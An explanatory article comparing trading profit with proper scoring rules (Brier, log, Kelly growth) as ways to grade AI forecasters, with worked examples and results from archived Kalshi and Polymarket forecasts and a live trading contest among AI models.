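# Trading profit versus proper scoring rules as ways to grade AI forecasters

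## What are the three ways to grade a forecaster?

An AI forecaster is a system, usually built around a large language model, that gives probabilities for future events, such as a central bank cutting rates in March or a candidate winning an election. Researchers and companies compare these systems with one another and with people in three ways. Some let the system trade on a prediction market, an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on events, and measure its profit. Others apply a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. Tournament organisers rank the system against human forecasters.

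All of these deal with the fact that a single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 80% was right. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, and nobody observes the chance itself. Meteorologists faced this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau described more than half a century of controversy over how to check weather forecasts, much of it because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The score he proposed is now standard for AI forecasters too.

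AI forecasters pose a further problem because they may already have access to the answer. Testing on past events is quick, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which date-restricted web searches returned later information. Live questions, whose answers do not yet exist, avoid this problem, but they can't be graded until the outcomes are known.

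### One question, three grades

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores AI agents on questions from the exchange Polymarket. In an example from the paper, a model gives an event a probability of p = 0.80. On the market, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise costs 60 cents, so the price is b = 0.60. The event happens.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here the event happened, so the model's forecast scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, and the price, treated as a forecast, scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Subtracting the model's score from the price's gives a market-relative score of +0.12. If the event had not happened, the model would have scored 0.64 and the price 0.36, giving a market-relative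 score of −0.28.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. With natural logarithms, the model scores ln 0.80 = −0.22 and the price scores ln 0.60 = −0.51. If the event had not happened, the model would have scored ln 0.20 = −1.61 and the price ln 0.40 = −0.92.

To grade the model by trading profit, suppose it buys one contract at 60 cents. It receives $1, a profit of 40 cents before fees; on the other outcome it would have lost its 60 cents. The calculation doesn't include the model's forecast of 0.80. A model with a forecast of 0.61 that bought one contract would have made the same 40 cents, and a model with a forecast of 0.80 that bought a thousand, if it could get them at that price, would have made $400. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prefer scores because profit mixes accuracy with timing,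 bet size and appetite for risk. Paleka and colleagues still see a use for profit. Once a system does well on the usual scores, they want to know what information it has that other forecasters lack, and they name market profit as a way to show that.

Ranking a model requires other forecasters to compare it with. If three people gave the same event 90%, 70% and 55%, the model comes second of four under either the Brier or the log score. It would also have come second if they had given 81%, 79% and 78%. A rank therefore adds a comparison with able people who forecast the same question, but doesn't show how far apart the forecasters were. In practice, organisers rank forecasters by their total scores over many questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus, for instance, uses a peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster's log score is than those of the other participants.

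### Why honesty gives the best expected score

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the field's standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by reporting something other than what it believes, and strictly proper if doing so always makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score passes the stricter test, and the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of the event. With probability q the forecaster's score is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so the expected score is

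q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can change (p − q)², which is zero only when p = q, but not q(1 − q), which comes from the event's unpredictability. For an event with a true probability of 0.70, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.80 has 0.22, and a forecast of 0.95 has about 0.27. No forecaster knows q, but the algebra is the same if q stands for the forecaster's own belief, so even a mistaken forecaster expects to do best by stating what it thinks.

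The market-relative score is also proper, because the price's score does not depend on p and subtracting it does not change which p is optimal. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores divided by a reference score, which meteorologists call skill scores, are generally improper.

For the log score the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so the maximum again lies at p = q. The expected cost of a wrong forecast is now

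q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory, in place of the Brier score's (p − q)².

The two rules therefore agree on honesty and disagree about how much an error costs. The gap is widest for confident misses, as the scores for an event that does not happen make plain:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
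| 0.99 | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

A forecaster can lose at most 1 on a question under the Brier score, but under the log score one wrong forecast made with certainty takes the average to minus infinity, however good the rest of the record. The rules also differ on rare events. Compared with stating the true probability, stating 50% when the truth is 60% raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.01, and so does stating 1% when the truth is 11%. The expected log penalty rises by 0.020 in the first case and 0.169 in the second. Someone who wants warnings of unlikely disasters therefore has good reason to prefer the log score, though an official who settles one question wrongly can then ruin the score of a forecaster who was right.

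Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the correct side of 50%. In the example, the model at 80% and the price at 60% both count as correct, so they get the same grade. For an event with a true probability of 0.70, every forecast above 0.50 has the same expected accuracy, 0.70. Honestly reporting 70% therefore gets the best possible expected accuracy, but so does reporting 51% or 99%. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery, who call this measure the zero-one score, class it as proper but not strictly proper. Paleka and colleagues would use it only as a sanity check.

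The linear score, another natural idea, is worse. It awards the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event's true probability is 0.70, a forecaster that honestly reports 0.70 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that claims the event is certain expects 0.70. The rule is improper outright because exaggeration raises the expected score.

### Splitting the Brier score

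An average Brier score does not by itself show what a forecaster is good or bad at. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that it splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short way to get them. Group the questions by the forecast they received, and note how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

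Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the frequency with which its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and ō. Both averages weight each group by its number of questions.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance and another ten a 20% chance. Six events in the first group happen and two in the second, so ō = 8/20 = 0.40 and the uncertainty is 0.24. The 20% group is perfectly calibrated and the 80% group is off by 0.20, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.20² = 0.02. Each group's frequency differs from the overall 0.40 by 0.20, so the resolution is 0.20² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22, and scoring the twenty forecasts one by one gives the same number.

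Siegert interprets the parts as differences between scores. If the forecaster had said the correct 60% instead of 80%, its Brier score would have been 0.20. The 0.02 reduction is its calibration error. A forecaster who gave 40% to everything would have scored 0.24, and the 0.04 difference between that and 0.20 is the resolution. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in weather forecast verification, note that a statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but cannot add resolution.

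Calibration alone is therefore a poor guide to usefulness. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because it gave the front-runners a 10% chance each and 20% of them won. But it has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, because its gain in resolution outweighs its calibration error.

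Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it can outweigh the other parts of the score. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, despite being equally skilled on both. A Brier score of 0.12 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions. When a model and a market price cover the same questions, the uncertainty cancels. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the market-relative score is then the model's advantage in resolution plus its advantage in calibration.

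Most forecasters give many different probabilities, so an analyst has to group nearby ones into bins to compute the split. Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly. If there are nearly as many bins as questions, the measured frequencies are mostly noise.

### Contracts, order books and open positions

Grading a forecaster by profit requires a market, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. An event contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is exactly 60% expects no gain from buying at the example's price of 60 cents, which is why people read the price as the market's probability. A trader who thinks the price is too high can sell the contract or buy the one on the opposite outcome.

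Some markets use an automated market maker, a formula that sets a price and changes it with every trade. The largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, instead use order books, which are lists of standing offers, each with a price and a number of contracts. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A quoted price of 60 cents may be just the midpoint between a bid of 59 and an ask of 61, so nobody can buy at 60 immediately.

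The difference grows with the size of the order. Suppose the order book offers 100 contracts at 61 cents, 200 at 63 and 300 at 66. A model that buys 400 at once takes all of the first two lots and 100 from the last, paying $253, or 63.25 cents each. If the event happens, it collects $400 and makes $147 before fees. It would have made $160 at the quoted midpoint of 60 cents. Buying at the ask instead of the midpoint accounts for $4 of the $13 difference, and using up the cheapest offers accounts for the other $9. The model would have earned more from the same forecast in a market with more liquidity, meaning more contracts on offer near the quoted price.

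Questions can also stay open for months. Whoever runs the contest usually wants standings sooner, and typically gets them by valuing open positions at current prices. Suppose the bid rises to 69 cents and the ask to 71. At the midpoint, the 400 contracts are worth $280, a gain of $27. At the bid, they are worth $276, a gain of $23, but only if buyers will take all 400 at that price, which they may not in a thin market. The question is still unresolved, and the contracts will end up worth either $400 or nothing. An interim profit shows that other traders moved towards the model's forecast. The model's forecast may have been right early, or the model and the traders may all be wrong.

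Scores can similarly depend on the crowd's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters, scores forecasts on questions that are still open against the human crowd's forecast.

### Close scores at the top

When AI forecasters were plainly worse than good human ones, the choice of grading method seldom changed the verdict, but they are no longer plainly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a series of Metaculus tournaments between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

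The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation.

With margins this thin, the choice of grading method can decide who wins. The summer tournament was a tie between teams, but Wilson's ranking of individuals has professionals in all of the top four places and six of the top ten. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots that ran over the same summer, a bot led on 20 August with 660.6 points to 620.6 for the best human, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written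 a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

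## When do a better score and a profit go together?

A model's score depends on its forecasts, but its profit also depends on how it bets, so comparing the two requires a rule for turning forecasts into bets. One simple rule is to buy in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. The profit from this rule is related to the Brier score by an exact formula.

Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model's market-relative Brier score is (b − x)² − (p − x)². Writing p − x as (p − b) − (x − b) and multiplying out gives

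(b − x)² − (p − x)² = 2(p − b)(x − b) − (p − b)².

A contract bought at the price b gains x − b, so the first term on the right is the profit from buying 2(p − b) contracts. If the forecast is below the price, this number is negative, and the model bets against the event. Moving the last term across gives

profit = market-relative Brier score + (p − b)².

The equation holds for each outcome, not just on average. With a forecast of 0.80 and a price of 0.60, the model buys 0.4 of a contract. If the event happens, its profit is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, which equals the market-relative score of 0.12 plus 0.04. If the event does not happen, its profit is −0.4 × 0.60 = −0.24, which equals the market-relative score of −0.28 plus 0.04.

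Since (p − b)² is never negative, a model that bets this way and beats the price on total Brier score always makes a profit before trading costs. The reverse does not hold. Let k be the share of the model's disagreement with the price that is justified, so that k = (q − b)/(p − b). If the price is 50%, the forecast 70% and the true probability 60%, half the disagreement is justified. In terms of k,

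expected profit = 2k(p − b)²
expected market-relative Brier score = (2k − 1)(p − b)².

A bet based on the forecast makes money on average if any of the forecast's disagreement with the price is justified, but the forecast beats the price on the Brier score only if more than half of that disagreement is justified.

Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60 and the model's forecast is 0.90. The price is too low, but by only a quarter as much as the forecast implies. The forecast is off by 0.30 and the price by 0.10, so the model's expected market-relative score is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. Yet the model buys 0.8 of a contract at an expected gain of 10 cents per contract, so it earns 8 cents on average.

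A perfect forecaster would do worse by this measure, because with a forecast of 0.60 it would buy only 0.2 of a contract and earn 0.02. Both forecasters' expected profit is 20 cents per dollar staked, but the overconfident one stakes four times as much. If a model's purchases don't move the price, its expected profit rises linearly with its forecast, so it can increase that profit by exaggerating, as it can increase its expected score under the linear score. Subtracting (p − b)² from the profit removes that incentive and leaves a proper score.

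### Kelly betting and the log score

When a bettor reinvests, gains and losses multiply, and the matching score is the log score. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a noisy private wire while bets are still open. Staking everything on each tip maximises expected wealth but leads to ruin with probability one, because a tip will eventually be wrong. Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, and this is the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

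If the bookmaker takes no cut, the answer is to divide all one's money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. A gambler with a forecast of 0.80 puts 80 cents of each dollar on the event and 20 cents against it. At prices of 60 and 40 cents, this buys 0.80/0.60 contracts on one side and 0.20/0.40 on the other. Only one side pays, so each dollar becomes

p/b if the event happens, or (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it does not.

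A pair of opposite contracts is worth $1, so the gambler can get the same result by holding some cash and betting on only one side. When p is above b, the fraction of the gambler's money to bet is (p − b)/(1 − b), which is half in this example. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) starts from that fraction and derives the same two multipliers.

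The logarithm of the first multiplier is ln p − ln b, and that of the second is ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − b). Each is the forecaster's log score minus the price's. Multipliers compound over a series of bets while their logarithms add up, so

ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = total market-relative log score.

Before costs, a Kelly bettor makes money if its total log score is higher than the price's and loses money if it is lower. This comparison has no extra term like (p − b)².

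The model that forecast 0.90 when the true probability was 0.60 now stakes 80% of its money at a price of 0.50, which leaves it with 1.8 times its wealth after a win and 0.2 times after a loss. Its expected wealth rises by 16% per bet, since 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16. But its expected log growth is 0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.29, so its typical wealth falls by about 25% per bet.

If the model starts with $100, its expected balance after ten such bets is $441. But the median result, six wins and four losses, leaves it with $5.44. It has a 17% chance of finishing ahead, which requires at least eight wins. Nearly half of the $441 comes from the 0.6% chance of ten straight wins, which would turn $100 into about $35,700.

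Whether this model is a good trader therefore depends on how it bets. It profits steadily with small fixed-scale bets but almost always goes broke with Kelly bets. Kelly noted that a gambler's right aim depends on whether he can reinvest his winnings. In his view, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and who cannot reinvest, should maximise his expected winnings.

Many practitioners bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet on a blend of one's own forecast and the price. Betting half the Kelly amount, for instance, is equivalent to a forecast halfway between the two. The table applies this to the same overconfident model:

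| Stake | Equivalent forecast | Market-relative log score | Change in expected wealth | Change in typical wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.90 | −0.291 | +16% | −25% |
| Half Kelly | 0.70 | −0.002 | +8% | −0.2% |
| Quarter Kelly | 0.60 | +0.020 | +4% | +2% |

The best fraction is a quarter, because a quarter of the model's disagreement with the price was justified. The model's forecasts contained useful information, but trading on them could make money grow only if they are first moved most of the way back to the price.

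If every trader is a Kelly bettor, each trader's wealth tracks their cumulative log score. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price in such a market is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their wealth. In a simulation, they gave 100 traders equal money and fixed forecasts spread at random between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the traders with forecasts near two-thirds held the most money.

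A trader can also outscore this market by only a limited amount. A trader that starts with 1% of the money can at most end up with all of it, a hundredfold gain, so its total log score can never exceed the price's by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however many questions there are. As the trader wins, its forecast counts for more in the price, so its advantage shrinks.

### Scores as profits from an order book

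The (p − b)² in the Brier identity is easiest to interpret if the price rises as the model buys. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that giving someone a proper scoring rule is equivalent to letting them choose how much to buy from a schedule of offers at gradually changing prices. The economist Robin Hanson credits him with this idea in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

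For the Brier score, the schedule has the same number of contracts at every price. Suppose there are two for each cent. Reporting honestly is then the same as buying until the price reaches one's own estimate. A trader who believes the chance is 80% and finds the price at 60 cents buys up to 80 cents and then stops, because the next contract would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth. The trader has bought 40 contracts at an average of 70 cents, and makes $12 if the event happens or loses $28 if it does not. These amounts are 100 times the market-relative scores of +0.12 and −0.28.

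The same 40 contracts would have cost $24 instead of $28 at a fixed price of 60 cents. The $4 saved is (p − b)², again multiplied by 100. Proportional bets earn more than the market-relative score because the price does not move against the bettor.

Other proper scores correspond to other schedules. The log score's schedule has 1/(t(1 − t)) contracts around each price t, in dollars, so it has about 25 times as many contracts near 99 cents as near 50. Because the schedules differ, a forecaster can beat a price on one proper score and lose to it on another.

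If the price is 0.90, the true probability 0.95 and the forecast 0.99, the forecast is off by 0.04 and the price by 0.05, so the forecast has the better expected Brier score, by 0.0009. On the Brier schedule, the forecaster buys more contracts below their expected value of 95 cents than above it. On the log schedule, it buys more than two-thirds of its contracts above 95 cents, and its expected market-relative log score is −0.025.

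A Kelly bettor with this forecast loses money in the long run, even though the forecast is closer to the truth than the price. The bettor stakes 90% of its wealth on every bet, gaining 10% with each win and losing 90% with each loss. In a typical run of 100 bets it wins 95 and loses 5, which turns $100 into less than $9. This would puzzle someone who checked only the forecast's Brier score, but the loss can be predicted exactly from its log score.

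In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) turns Savage's schedule into a market that many people can use. Hanson notes that scoring rules get an estimate from one person but provide no way to combine several people's estimates. Ordinary betting markets combine estimates but need several people who want to trade the same contract at the same time. Hanson's market scoring rule always has a current estimate, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced.

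The logarithmic version is the best known. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) describes it, a trader who moves the estimate from b to p receives a constant times ln(p/b) if the event happens. Suppose the constant is $100 and the opening estimate is 50%. One trader raises the estimate to 60%, another then raises it to 80%, and the event happens. The first earns 100 ln(0.60/0.50) = $18.23 and the second earns 100 ln(0.80/0.60) = $28.77.

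Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last score and the first. That is $47 here, and it could not have exceeded 100 ln 2 = $69.31, however many people traded. Hanson points out that the sponsor's payment makes trading worthwhile for anyone who disagrees with the current estimate. In an ordinary market, one trader's gain has to come from another's loss.

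*A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) describes how each market scoring rule is equivalent to an automated market maker. In such a market, a trader who moves the price to their forecast earns a profit equal to their market-relative score, so they can pursue profit without thinking about scores. A trader who arrives after the price is already right makes no profit and gets a market-relative score of zero.

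### Profit in a market with an order book

In July 2026, Gu and colleagues extended Hanson's result to the order books of Kalshi and Polymarket, where it does not directly apply. They begin with the puzzle that a forecaster can be more accurate than a market and still lose money trading in it.

Their result works for any proper scoring rule. Let G(p) be the score that a forecaster expects when it believes p and says so. With the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The bettor buys a number of contracts equal to the slope of G at its forecast minus the slope at the price. For the Brier score that number is 2(p − b), as before. For the log score it is the difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(b/(1 − b)). Gu and colleagues call this proper betting, and they prove that

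expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the expected market-relative score. Divergence measures how far apart the forecast and the price are, using (p − b)² for the Brier score and a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score. Liquidity loss is the extra cost of buying contracts above the quoted price.

In the order book example from the previous section, the model with a forecast of 0.80 bought 400 contracts when the quoted price was 60 cents. This is the Brier bet of 0.4 contracts multiplied by 1,000. When the event happened, the score gap was worth $120 and the divergence $40. The model paid $13 more in total for its contracts than they would have cost at the quoted price, so its profit was 120 + 40 − 13 = $147, which matches the earlier calculation.

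A better expected score guarantees an expected profit as long as the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss. In the example, the divergence exceeded the liquidity loss by $27. This margin disappears as bets grow, because doubling the bet doubles the divergence but more than doubles the liquidity loss once the cheap offers are gone. With an automated market maker whose formula matches the scoring rule, the two are always equal, so they cancel, which gives Hanson's result. Where there is a spread, the bettor compares its forecast with the price it would pay, and does nothing if the forecast lies between the bid and the ask.

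The formula also shows how dollar profit differs from Kelly growth under the same log score. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 0.90, a price of 0.50 and a true probability of 0.60, a bettor using the log version of proper betting buys 2.2 contracts and expects to make 22 cents. That profit is the sum of the score gap (−0.29) and the divergence (+0.51). The expected change in a Kelly bettor's log wealth is just the score gap, −0.29.

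Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only strategy that profits whenever the forecast has a better expected score than the price. Strategies that differ only in scale count as the same, and the scale may change from one question to the next. On a single yes-or-no question, the theorem therefore determines only which side to bet on. If a forecast beats the price on a proper score, the true probability must lie on the forecast's side of the price, so a bet of any size on that side has a positive expected profit.

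The theorem matters more with three or more possible outcomes, because a model can then score better than the market and still lose money by betting on only one of them. Suppose candidates A, B and C trade at 40, 40 and 20 cents, and a model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Their true chances are 35%, 20% and 45%. The model is wrong about A and C but right to put B below its market price, and its total squared error is 0.095, compared with the market's 0.105. If it buys only A, it loses 5 cents per contract on average. Under proper betting, it buys 0.2 contracts on A and sells 0.2 on B. On average, it loses 1 cent on A and makes 4 cents on B. The net profit of $0.03 equals the score gap of 0.01 plus the divergence of 0.02.

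Bet sizes matter again when the better score is an average over many questions. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts. On one question, the price is 40% and the model correctly forecasts 70%. On each of the other nine, the price is 50%, the model forecasts 54% and the true probability is 46%. The model has a better average score than the price because its one large correction outweighs the nine small errors. But if it buys one contract on every question, its expected profit is 30 cents on the first and its expected loss is 4 cents on each of the others, for a total expected loss of 6 cents. If it instead bets in proportion to its disagreement with the price, its expected profit is 15 cents.

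For a trader that keeps adjusting its position, the same equation holds from one moment to the next, with the next price in place of the outcome. The trader earns money by predicting where the price will go, so it can profit when the price moves further from the truth, provided it sells before settlement.

### A test on 94,453 forecasts

To study this in AI models, Gu and colleagues used 94,453 archived forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket questions, gathered with their partner Sooth Labs. The forecasts came from 18 entries, each covering at least 600 resolved events, and some entries were the same model with different prompts. The data included the bid and ask prices at the time of each forecast and the eventual outcome, so the researchers could calculate what different betting strategies would have earned. They assumed that the bets would not have moved prices, so the liquidity loss is zero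 and the return equals the score gap plus the divergence.

The table gives some of the results for Brier betting, as percentages of the money staked. Letters mark prompt versions. The last column, k, is the share of each entry's disagreement with the price that was justified. It is the return divided by twice the divergence, and large disagreements count for more in it.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | Justified share (k) |
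|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −0.07 |

Five of the 18 entries scored better than the market, and all five made money. Of the 13 that scored worse, five made money and eight lost it. GPT-5.5 (B) is the clearest case of a profit with a worse score. The 95% confidence interval for its return runs from +2.3% to +33.3%, while the intervals for the other four profitable entries in this group include zero. About a quarter of GPT-5.5 (B)'s disagreement with the market was justified, much as in the example with a forecast of 0.90.

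A large value in the divergence column does not by itself mean a profit. A forecaster that added random errors to a correct price would have a large divergence and an equally large negative score gap, so it would break even before costs. GPT-5.4 looks much like this forecaster. Its disagreements with the market were large, but on average they contained no useful information.

A positive return that is too large to be luck shows that a model's forecasts contain information that the price does not yet reflect. Whenever k is positive, moving the price the fraction k of the way towards the model's forecast gives a blend with a better Brier score than the price on the same questions. GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecasts therefore contained useful information, although they were less accurate than the market price when used on their own, which is what the score gap measures.

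Returns also depend on how much a model disagrees with the market. Claude Fable 5 had a slightly larger score gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) and a higher justified share, but its return was ten points lower because its forecasts stayed closer to the market price. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, and the entries did not all cover the same events, so this does not prove that Gemini was the better trader.

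Betting strategy made a large difference for the better forecasters. For Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), Brier betting returned 30 percentage points more than placing an equal bet on every market, and 39 more than a cautious strategy that bet least where the disagreement was greatest. For Claude Fable 5, the gaps were 27 and 34 points. Among entries with worse scores than the market, the differences were mostly small or uncertain, as expected when there is little information to bet on.

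Kelly betting had the most extreme results. It lost the whole stake for many entries, including Claude Fable 5, but returned about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a very large margin of error. Gu and colleagues blame Kelly betting for treating every disagreement with the market as fully justified. That is a weakness, but their test may exaggerate it. They give the stake as |p − b|/(1 − b) for bets in both directions and allow borrowing when it exceeds the money available. This formula is right for bets on an event, but for bets against it the divisor should be b, if b is still the price of the event. With that divisor, a Kelly stake on a single contract never exceeds the bettor's wealth.

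The researchers also tested how much returns could vary among forecasters with the same Brier score. They created four kinds of forecaster by shifting real market prices towards or away from the known outcomes, then adjusted them until their scores matched. When all four beat the market's score by the same amount, Brier betting returned between 38% and 49%. When all four trailed it by the same amount, losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

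The forecaster that stayed closest to the price lost the most. Its disagreements with the market were so small that it had to be on the wrong side of the price more than nine times in ten to score as far behind the market as the others. A forecaster with larger disagreements can score just as poorly while being on the right side far more often. Because these forecasters are made up, they show which results are possible but not how common each kind of forecaster is among real models.

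Real forecasters with worse scores can also lose less money. In an earlier batch of forecasts, DeepSeek R1 had a much worse score than its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, and was less well calibrated, but it lost 5.4% of the money staked while V3.2 lost 12.8%. The two models answered different sets of questions, which may account for some of the gap. None of these archive returns includes the cost of moving the market, although Gu and colleagues also ran a small live trial on Kalshi, where real offers limited what their model could buy.

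## What happened when AI models were graded by trading?

The archive returns in the previous section came from formulas that turned each forecast into a bet. A model that trades for itself also has to choose its markets, decide how much to stake and when to sell, and find someone willing to trade at its price. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left all of these decisions to the models.

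From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models traded on Kalshi with $10,000 of real money each. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent results. It could search the web, write notes for later and place orders. All six had the same instructions to act independently and make as much money as possible. They could trade only in 29 recurring series of contracts, on subjects such as temperatures, share indices, bitcoin and film awards, and could put at most 15% of their money into any one market. Zhang and colleagues valued open positions at the bid price.

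| Model | Kalshi trades | Settled positions won | Return by 14 February | Final Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | 51.9% | −4.4% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −25.3% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
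| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −26.8% | −30.8% | 0.00% (no trades) |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, 24% on average. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets, so the contest mostly tested weather forecasting.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to accuracy. Apart from GLM-4.7, the models rank in the same order by the share of settled positions they won as by final return. But a win rate doesn't account for the price paid. Before fees, a trader breaks even by winning 80% of positions bought at 80 cents, but only 10% of those bought at 10 cents. GLM-4.7 came first although it won fewer than a third of its settled positions, while Grok 4.20 won more than half and still lost a fifth of its money.

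The end date also mattered. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February and would have been the clear winner if the contest had ended that day. Five days later, several related positions settled against it, and it lost 9% of its account in just over five hours.

The 15% limit also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents should be able to bet heavily on it. The Kelly stake would be 75% of the account, five times the limit. But without a limit, one bad bet could have ended a model's participation.

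Most models lost money on average on positions they sold before settlement, and they did worse on those than on positions they held to the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models sold winners too soon or kept losers too long. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selling early, because a model may choose to sell positions that are already losing money.

Even a good decision could fail in execution. The models' price data was sometimes out of date by the time they ordered, and Kalshi often rejected orders because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price. Spreads were also wide, often 2 to 5 cents.

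### The same models on Polymarket

From 9 February, the six models could also trade real money on Polymarket, and by 9 March they had lost only 1.1% on average. That average includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which came last on Kalshi but ranked first on Polymarket because it never traded there. Without it, the average loss was 1.4%.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks, but that number does not fit their other results. The models were down 13.8% on Kalshi by 14 February and 24% by 9 March, so they lost only about 10% of their starting money in the last 23 days. The gap between the exchanges was still large, but probably less than half the size they report.

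Part of the gap comes from how much the models traded. Together they made about 51 trades a day on Kalshi and 17 on Polymarket. They also lost less per trade on Polymarket, about $1.40 compared with $4.90 on Kalshi, assuming their Polymarket accounts also started with $10,000. Their Polymarket bets may have been better or just smaller. The return on the whole account doesn't show which, because it includes money left in cash, which neither gains nor loses.

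The choice of markets also differed. On Polymarket, the models could search the entire exchange by keyword, category or trading volume, using tools that screened out markets with little liquidity. They also had different instructions and extra planning tools. The differences in order rules probably mattered less. Kalshi accounts traded whole contracts and closed a position by buying the opposite side, whereas Polymarket accounts could trade fractions and sell directly. Closing a position has the same financial effect either way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices.

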